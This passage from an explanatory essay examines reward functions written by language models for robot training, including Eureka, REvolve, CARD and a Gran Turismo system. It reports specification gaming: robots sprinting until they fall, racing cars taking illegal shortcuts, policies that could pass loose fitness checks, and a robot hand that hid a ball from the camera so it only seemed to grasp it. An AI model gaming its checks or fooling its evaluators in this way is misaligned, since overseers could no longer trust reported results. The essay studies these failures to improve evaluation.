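The log doesn't show the robot exploiting this, because its average torso height hardly changed. The height term may have little to do with that, because the attempt ends if the torso drops too low, and a fast robot would then lose all the speed reward it would have earned afterwards.

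The formula may have encouraged a different problem: sprinting until the robot falls over. The average attempt grew from 32 steps to about 136, then levelled off, which suggests most attempts were ending in falls. At the final averages, an attempt earns about 28,000 over its 136 steps. A robot running steadily at 3 m/s earns about 23 per step, so it would need roughly 1,200 steps to match that. Discounting later rewards would make the steady run look even worse.

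### What GPT-4 changed after seeing the log

GPT-4 received these statistics and rewrote the reward as

r = e^(v/5) + e^(h/10) − e^(‖a‖/5),

where ‖a‖ is the size of the robot's action. The score F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Each figure is the best reading from a single training run, so some of the gain could be luck, but a softer speed term and an energy penalty are both reasonable repairs.

The next table shows how much extra speed offsets 10 centimetres of height under each version. The last row is a hypothetical version in which GPT-4 softened the speed term but left the height term unchanged.

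| Speed and height terms | Standing still (m/s) | At 5.3 m/s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| e^v + e^h (before) | 0.27 | 0.0015 |
| e^(v/5) + e^(h/10) (GPT-4's revision) | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| e^(v/5) + e^h (hypothetical) | 1.35 | 0.51 |

The revision made the balance much steadier, and for a fast robot it made height worth about 13 times more. But GPT-4 also divided the height by 10, apparently to help balance the terms. Dividing by a larger number weakens a term of this kind, and without that change height would have been worth about 26 times more again at full speed.

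The softer speed term also gives the new energy penalty some effect. Doubling the size of the action from 2 to 4 lowers the reward by 0.73. To make up for that, a robot at 5.3 m/s would have to run 1.1 m/s faster under the new speed term, but only 0.004 m/s faster under the old one. If GPT-4 had added the same penalty to the old reward, the code would have looked just as sensible, but the penalty would have had almost no effect at high speed.

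GPT-4 made this repair after a full training run had shown how large the speed term could get. To prevent the problem in advance, it would have had to guess that the humanoid would reach several metres per second, or avoid unbounded terms on principle. People have since put that principle into prompts. *RDA* (2026) runs its own version of Eureka with GPT-5, using a prompt that requires every term to lie between 0 and 1 before weighting. Under that rule, the speed term could not have grown to 60 times the height term unless GPT-4 had chosen such lopsided weights.

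### Larger policies and sudden failures

We can't isolate the effect of optimiser strength from a single log, because other things also change during training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran controlled experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments, covering traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, and varied how strongly they optimised them. They trained each policy on a faulty reward and scored it on a separate true reward.

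Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. True reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine faulty rewards. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular size. They call these sudden drops phase transitions because the policy switches to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the traffic rewards favoured high average speed, like the proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' highway test. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, as in that test. Someone who tried only smaller networks would have seen sensible merging and had no reason to distrust the reward.

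Pan and colleagues sort their faulty rewards into three types:

| What is wrong with the reward | Number tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different quantity stands in for the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measures only part of the area that matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This mildly supports the case for prevention. Larger networks mostly did no harm when the reward included the right quantities, even with poor weights, so a language model that includes the right terms might avoid much of the damage. But nine hand-picked rewards are far too few to rely on, and one of the apparently harmless ones is doubtful. This table, which is about network size, counts the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement as harmless. When Pan and colleagues trained on that reward for more steps, the true reward rose at first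 and then fell.

They also tested finer control in the traffic task by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount, then making that amount smaller. As control became finer, the faulty reward used in training stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so a designer watching only the training reward would have missed the decline.

A stronger optimiser doesn't always make things worse. One Riverraid reward paid the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true score went up as well. (Some policies instead used a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

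Whether the insulin result counts as a failure also depends on who is judging. The faulty reward measured the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the health risk further but used more insulin, which cost more overall. Pan and colleagues take the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment and count this as a failure, but plenty of doctors would prefer the larger networks' policy.

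Because the drops can be sudden, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could spot a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. Results varied by task, and one detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task, where guessing would score 50%.

None of these rewards came from a language model, and none of the environments involves a walking robot or a robot arm. The researchers also set out to write faulty rewards, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often a generated reward would fail. But the experiments support Krakovna and colleagues' point that a stronger optimiser can break an unchanged reward.

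### Can any reward be safe from every optimiser?

In theory, hardly any can. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards a policy expects to earn under each. If one reward is the true goal and the other is a proxy, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy score and makes the real outcome worse. A pair is unhackable if no such policies exist.

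Their main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. On this set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same total or both rank all policies identically.

The proof relies on writing the total reward as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. This is a weighted sum, so each reward has one fixed direction in which changing the visit counts increases the total. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. A robot that can adjust its probabilities freely can always make such a change. The same holds if the set contains only policies that are close to the best possible under the proxy, so discarding the bad policies doesn't help.

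Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room half the time. Cleaning the kitchen always and the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner and 0.5 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 to the owner and 1 under the proxy, so the worse option scores higher under the proxy.

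For generated rewards, this means that adding penalty terms can't make a reward completely safe unless it ends up ranking every policy exactly as the designer would. The same is true of expert-written rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that either kind is safer. Two rewards also count as hackable however small their disagreement is, even if the designer loses only a thousandth of a point in the worst case.

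The theorem is even less useful for predicting what a particular training run will do. Training passes through a finite number of policies, and the two rewards may never rank any two of them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of distinct policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. However, this result doesn't identify the proxy, and nobody knows in advance which policies training will produce. Training for longer adds policies to the set, and any of them could create the first pair that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

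Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They think training on the proxy is unlikely to find complex behaviour that does well on the true reward but poorly on the proxy, so they worry about it much less than the reverse. Simple behaviour of this kind does concern them, because it could appear early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy, and the true reward could then fall later. They also cite a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, for which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that went so far beyond earlier results that it broke the simulator. They advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a policy before using it.

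### Generated rewards at different stages of training

Systems like Eureka choose among rewards after training runs of a fixed length, so it matters whether the best reward for a beginner policy is also the best for a skilled one. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on FrankaCabinet, the cabinet-opening task. They paused training at a checkpoint, made several copies of the policy, and trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward. The reward whose copy then succeeded most often counted as the best.

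With three hand-written candidate rewards, none won reliably at the first checkpoint for any training length tested. Later checkpoints had reliable winners, but which reward won could depend on how long the copies trained. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward won most often when the copies trained for 50 or 100 updates, and a different one won every time when they trained for 400. A search that uses short training runs could therefore discard the reward that would have won with longer ones.

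Wu and colleagues then used sets of rewards written by a language model. The winning reward changed during training in 87.5% of cases for one set and 50% for the other. Using an easier reward for the first 50 epochs before switching raised the average peak success score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in the other. These numbers are uncertain because results varied greatly between runs, and the paper gives both 0.298 and 0.125 for what appears to be the same follow-up test.

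Success also fell with further training. With the hand-written reward meant to match the task most faithfully, success peaked at an average of 0.215 and ended at 0.022. This could be specification gaming, if the reward kept rising while success fell. It could equally be an unstable learning algorithm forgetting what it had learned, in which case the reward would have fallen too. The published tables don't include the training reward, so we can't tell from them which happened. Wu and colleagues were studying when a reward is useful for learning, not whether a policy eventually games it.

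Two newer approaches change how skilled the policy is when they test a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one Eureka successor that starts training on each candidate reward from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one, and another that periodically restarts the weaker policies from the best. This saves computation, but a policy may also inherit training from several earlier rewards, so a trick that takes a long time to discover is more likely to appear.

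*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closest to testing longer training after a repair. Its method adds a learned correction to a faulty reward. The researchers then trained new policies on the corrected reward for more steps than they had used while learning the correction. The correction still worked in a traffic environment, and results improved in a pandemic environment, but performance in a glucose environment got worse when training ran for much longer. They recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as the repair used, which implies that the repair may work for only one strength of optimiser.

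### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would take generated rewards with sensible-looking penalties, leave their code unchanged, and train on them with steadily stronger optimisers. *MLREF* (2026) has part of the setup. It uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write rewards, trains on each candidate for 3,000 epochs, and then trains on the final reward from scratch for 20,000 epochs to evaluate it. An easy first step would be to compare the robot's behaviour at 3,000 and 20,000 epochs under the same reward.

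A current language model is also easy to include. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a Eureka-style loop with GPT-6 Astra in the Isaac Lab simulator. It tries two candidates in each of two rounds, compared with 80 candidates in one of Eureka's original runs, and trains a new policy for each. GPT-6 Astra's reward code would test current models' judgement much better than GPT-4's code from 2023.

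The test could work as follows:

1. Take several generated rewards for a task, the expert reward, and a copy of each generated reward with its penalty terms removed.
2. Train on each one for the usual number of steps, then for 3, 10 and 30 times as many. Repeat with larger networks and finer control, using at least five runs per setting, since results vary so much.
3. Record the training reward together with measurements that played no part in writing or selecting it, such as motor torque, joint angles, foot contacts and ratings from people who watch the robot.
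4. Run the policies in a second simulator as well, and on a real robot where that is safe.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a suitable warning sign, a training step where the proxy reward rises and independently measured performance falls. The paper notes that this sign misses exploits that are present from the start or that raise the proxy without changing real performance. The sign would also miss Pan and colleagues' finer-control result, where the proxy stayed flat while the true reward fell.

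If the penalties prevent gaming, the warning sign should appear later with them than without them, or not at all, and none of the independent measurements should get worse. If the penalties only move it, the penalised behaviour should stay rare while something else gets worse. For example, a robot might keep its torso up and its torque low but start to slide its feet.

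## If rewards are selected by a score, does the gaming move to the score?

Longer training gives a policy more opportunity to exploit a single reward. Eureka also tries many rewards and keeps the one whose policy scores highest on the fitness function F. If F has a loophole, Eureka can select a reward because its policy exploits that loophole, even if the reward's penalty terms look sensible.

### Two searches, one inside the other

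Training is the inner search. For a given reward R, it looks for the policy that collects the most reward:

π_R ≈ argmax_π J_R(π),

where J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn. The outer search compares the trained policies and keeps the reward with the highest score:

R* = argmax_R F(π_R).

A penalty term therefore survives only if the policy trained with it scores well on F.

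The outer search is a much weaker optimiser than training. Training adjusts a whole neural network over thousands of rounds, whereas Eureka compares at most 80 policies in one run and 400 across the five runs for a task. Selection alone probably wouldn't find an intricate trick in so few tries. But a generated reward often resembles F, and GPT-4 also revises the reward to raise F. If both the reward and F depend on the distance from a spout to a bucket, then training on the reward will also find the easiest way to satisfy F.

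### What Eureka's scores check

Ma and colleagues list the fitness function for every task, and many of them check much less than the instruction asks for. In Kettle, the instruction is to pour water, simulated as many small balls, from the kettle into the bucket. But the fitness function measures only how close the spout is to the bucket, so a high score doesn't require tilting the kettle or pouring out any balls.

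GPT-4's revision of the expert Kettle reward, which raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91, has no term for water or tilt either. The success rate measures only how often the spout reached the bucket, whether or not the robot poured anything.

The last column of this table lists behaviour that would also satisfy F, going by the printed formulas.

| Task | Instruction | What F requires | What could also pass |
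|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Spout within 0.05 of the bucket | Holding a full kettle upright beside the bucket |
| GraspAndPlace | Pick up an object and put it in a bucket | Object within 0.2 of the bucket | Leaving the object on the table next to the bucket |
| BottleCap | Open a bottle without letting the cap fall | A distance above 0.03, presumably from cap to bottle | Flicking the cap onto the floor |
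| PushBlock | Push two blocks to separate goals | Both blocks at their goals, with half marks for the left one alone | Ignoring the right block, for half marks |
| SwingCup | Hold and swing a cup with both hands | Cup within 45° of the target orientation | Turning the cup with one hand |
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Progress from one moment to the next | Any fast gait, however violent |

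GraspAndPlace uses the object's distance to the bucket as a proxy for the object being inside it, which is the same reasoning behind the Lego arm's faulty reward. If the bucket can move, a hand can also reduce this distance by pushing the bucket towards the object.

One of the printed formulas may be wrong. In DoorOpenOutward, the robot has to open a door, but F requires a door-handle distance below 0.5. The two door-closing tasks have the same condition, while the other opening task requires a distance above 0.5. If Ma and colleagues ran the formula as printed, the search would have favoured rewards that keep the door shut. The formula could also be a misprint, or the tasks could measure the distance differently.

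The benchmark designers wrote these checks, which were probably good enough for their original purpose. The designers' expert Kettle reward already guides the hands to the handles, so the check only had to count how often a policy finished a movement that the reward had shaped. Eureka uses the same formula, F, for a much more demanding task, which is to choose among rewards that might shape the movement in any number of ways.

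### How much of a winning score is luck?

Even with a perfect F, picking the best of many noisy results inflates the winning score. Suppose every candidate reward would average 0.50 on F over many training runs, and single runs vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Eureka scores each candidate on one run, so the winner will usually be a reward that scored above 0.50 by chance.

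Suppose instead that the runs involve no luck, but F overrates some policies and underrates others by the same typical amount. Every policy's true quality is still 0.50. The winner gets the same inflated score, but training it again doesn't lower the score.

| Candidates compared | Winner's average score | After retraining, if luck caused the spread | After retraining, if errors in F caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
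| 16 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Eureka repeats training five more times with the final reward, which removes most of the effect of luck but doesn't correct errors in the score F. A policy that holds the kettle upright next to the bucket without pouring will pass all five times.

The table exaggerates the problem because real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. The runs do seem noisy, though. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 0.11 for the expert Kettle reward, but the rate never exceeds 0.01 in the training log printed with it.

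Noise can also make Eureka discard a good reward. Suppose one of 16 candidates truly averages 0.55 and the other 15 average 0.50, with the same spread as before. The better reward scores highest only about 14% of the time. If its advantage came from a useful precaution, Eureka would usually discard that precaution, because the next round starts from the top scorer alone.

### Possible gaming and reported gaming

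A gap in F only makes gaming possible. To show that a policy gamed F, someone has to examine what a high-scoring policy does and find that it isn't doing the task. Ma and colleagues report a success rate for Kettle but don't count the balls that landed in the bucket, so we can't tell from the Kettle result whether the policy gamed F.

Their Humanoid results show that people can dislike the policy that F selects. That isn't quite gaming, because the instruction was to run as fast as possible and the policy did. The robot dog that dragged three of its feet along the ground in simulation is closer to gaming, since it scored well on F there and then fell over in reality.

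In another case, from the racing game Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues judged their final cars by finishing place and at first planned to measure sportsmanship by collision time, as other racing papers do. Some cars gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers added a second measure, the time a car spends off the track.

The cars' cheating would have improved their finishing place. But the system didn't use finishing place to select rewards, so selection on that score can't have caused the shortcuts. The case shows that training on a generated reward can produce cheating that scores well on a plausible F. A Eureka-style search that used finishing place as F would have kept the reward that led to the shortcuts.

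The repaired evaluation still has a gap, though a smaller one. A car drops to last place if its collision time or off-track time exceeds a limit, and the researchers set each limit at the worst value among five training runs of GT Sophy, the champion agent. Below the collision limit, bumping into other cars carries no penalty. The evaluation also leaves out the best and worst quarters of each car's 100 races, so a car that drives terribly once in ten races could still score well.

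### Replacing the score with people

An alternative is to have a person watch the robot, as in the Eureka variant where a person comments on the Humanoid's gait. In that variant, GPT-4 writes only one reward per round, and the published run has five rewards and four short comments in everyday language.

Most of the 20 students who compared videos preferred the resulting policy to the best one from the standard search, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. Judged by the students' preferences, four comments led to a better policy than a search guided by F.

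The study compares one video with another, though, so it provides little evidence of how reliably human feedback works. A person replacing F in a standard Eureka run would also have to watch up to 80 policies.

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, turn people's preferences into the fitness score itself. They tested the method on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. It works as follows:

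1. GPT-4 writes a population of reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. It divides the rewards into several groups, which evolve separately with occasional exchanges.
2. People watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for the aspects of the behaviour that were good or need work.
3. The system converts the choices into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players.
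4. GPT-4 makes new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining the best terms of two. Highly rated rewards are more likely to become parents.
5. A new reward joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average.

In the standard Elo system, the probability that people prefer policy A to policy B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)),

where E_A and E_B are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that people should prefer A about 64% of the time.

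Hazra and colleagues report that their rewards considerably outperform Eureka's for the same number of candidates. Keeping every reward that scores above the average also discards fewer good rewards. In the earlier example, the reward that truly averages 0.55 would score above 0.50 about 69% of the time, but it had the highest score only 14% of the time.

But people can only rate what a clip shows. A motor running near its limit looks much like one that isn't, and a 40-second clip may not contain a rare failure. Somebody also has to decide in advance which aspects of driving the tick boxes list, just as an engineer has to decide which terms belong in a reward. Elo ratings are relative, so the top policy could have a high rating simply because the others were worse.

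### Checking a reward against recorded attempts

It takes less computation to test a reward on behaviour that the robot has already produced. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CARD that does this. CARD trains a policy on GPT-4's first reward and saves some of the attempts, labelled as successes or failures. GPT-4 then revises the reward, and CARD checks whether the new version ranks the successes above the failures.

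In the strict form of the test, a reward r passes if

min over successes of (1/|τ|) Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) > max over failures of (1/|τ|) Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

where τ is an attempt and |τ| is its number of steps. The worst success must therefore earn more per step than the best failure. In practice CARD accepts a reward if enough of the comparisons come out right, apparently at least 80%. If the reward fails, CARD skips the training run and tells GPT-4 that its ranking was wrong.

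This saves many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. CARD used about 14,000 per task, and Eureka used about 663,000. On 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD's policies roughly matched or outperformed those trained on expert rewards.

Sun and colleagues say that the test needs no ground-truth reward, but it does require a record of which attempts succeeded. Any gap in that success check carries over to the test. For example, if the check counted an upright kettle as a success, a reward that favoured upright kettles would pass. The test also covers only tricks that appear in the saved attempts, so a new one would go unnoticed until after training.

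Dividing by the number of steps creates another weakness. Sun and colleagues do this because many environments end an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, which gives failures more time to collect reward. But training maximises the total, so a reward can pass the test and still make failure more profitable. Here is an invented example for a robot that has to open a drawer:

| Attempt | Steps | Reward per step | Total reward |
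|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer, which ends the attempt | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Holds the handle until time runs out | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |

The successful attempt earns more per step, so the reward passes. A policy trained on it would learn to hold the handle, as Popov and colleagues' arm held on to its brick. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 24 for the successful attempt and 43 for holding, so holding still earns more. Comparing totals as well as per-step rewards would expose the problem before training.

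CARD's example of a revised reward shows why success checks are still appealing. In a door-unlocking task, GPT-4 responded to a failed ranking by adding a bonus of 10 for completing the task. The code gives the bonus when the object is within 0.05 of its goal and the gripper is between 20% and 80% open, which GPT-4 describes in a comment as a sign of holding. An empty, half-open gripper would satisfy the second condition, but that hardly matters because the lock would still have to be in the right place. The policy's success rate rose significantly after this change, although GPT-4 had altered other terms too.

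### A vision-language model as the judge

The Gran Turismo system tries to do without F and without most of the human labour. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, compares the trained cars. The instruction is to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and each round goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions.
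2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the judge's choices from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one car on each of the five rewards, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of cars, using video and a frame-by-frame data feed from the game. A statistical model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watches the top car and writes feedback, which GPT-4o uses to revise the winning reward.

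After four rounds, the system trains a new car on the final reward for the full training time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran the procedure ten times with different random seeds. They also ran a version in which GPT-4o writes only one reward per round, so there is nothing to judge, and another in which a language model writes the feedback.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human feedback |
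|---|---|---|---|
| Final cars within the limits on collisions and off-track time | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final cars with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best car's average distance from the leader (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 |

GT Sophy's average distance was 318 metres, and a human expert's was 549 metres. So the best generated rewards produced cars that raced very well.

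The judge doesn't seem to be the reason the cars stayed within the rules. Seven of the ten final cars broke the limits when the same judge chose among them without human feedback, but only two did with human feedback and no judge. The judge may have helped with speed and consistency, but the differences between the first two columns are small enough to be chance.

However, the prompt for the automated feedback limited the language model to describing the car's behaviour objectively, without judging whether it was good or bad. But the researcher could presumably write that the car was hitting other cars too often. Asking the model for criticism would be a fairer test of whether the human is necessary.

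The filter in step 2 probably contributed little. Its score for a reward is

σ = (2P − N) / N,

where N is the number of earlier comparisons and P is how many of them the reward ranks the same way as the judge. The score is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement half the time and −1 for none. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that it predicted the judge's later choices comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 comparisons. Their runs collected 10 per round, and the first round had none to use. If the judge had a blind spot, a filter with more data would reproduce it.

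To check the judge, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of cars. People agreed with each other 79% of the time. The judge's choices matched theirs 74% of the time when it had both video and the game's own measurements, 71% with the measurements alone, and 63% with video alone. Guessing would give 50%. The judge was therefore getting most of its information from the measurements, which a robot in the real world may not have.

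These agreement rates also come from ordinary pairs of cars, so they don't show how well the judge handles a car that only looks well behaved, which is the kind that selection would favour. The judge sees only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, of a four-lap run that lasts 10 to 30 minutes. A car that drives politely for three minutes and badly afterwards could win every comparison.

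### A hand that only seemed to hold the ball

A policy can fool a judge who relies on video. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from people's choices between short clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The trick worked because people were judging flat images from a camera angle that gave them little information about depth. Nobody had written a faulty formula, and the judges were probably sincere and careful. A second camera or a contact sensor would have exposed the trick.

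REvolve's evaluators and the Gran Turismo judge could miss something in the same way. But in Christiano and colleagues' method, human choices shaped the reward the policy trained on, so training could push directly towards whatever looked good. In REvolve and Gran Turismo, the judges compare only finished policies, so a policy is far less likely to drift towards behaviour that fools them.

### Is a simple check easier to get right?

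Moving the problem into F could still be progress if F is easier to write than a full reward. Hazra and colleagues doubt that it is. They describe a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward just as easily.

That seems wrong for tasks with a clear end state. "1 if stacked, 0 if not" was a good description of what Popov and colleagues wanted, and it failed only because their arm couldn't learn from it. A fitness function doesn't have to guide learning, so it can be strict, slow to compute and useless for training a new policy. It can also use information the robot will never have, such as the exact position of every ball.

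The gaps in Eureka's checks also look easy to fix. For Kettle, F could count the balls in the bucket at the end of the attempt. For GraspAndPlace, it could require the object to be below the rim and inside the walls. Writing either condition takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of reinforcement learning, whereas repairing a reward with five interacting terms may take many training runs. The designer can then test the check on a few recorded attempts, including some deliberate cheats.

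An end-state check doesn't measure how the robot gets there, and Ma and colleagues accept that some goals, such as running with a stable gait, are hard to put into a formula. Considerate driving is hard to define in the same way. Hazra and colleagues' objection is much stronger for these tasks, because a score that captured good movement would need most of the terms that a good reward needs, and could go wrong in the same ways.
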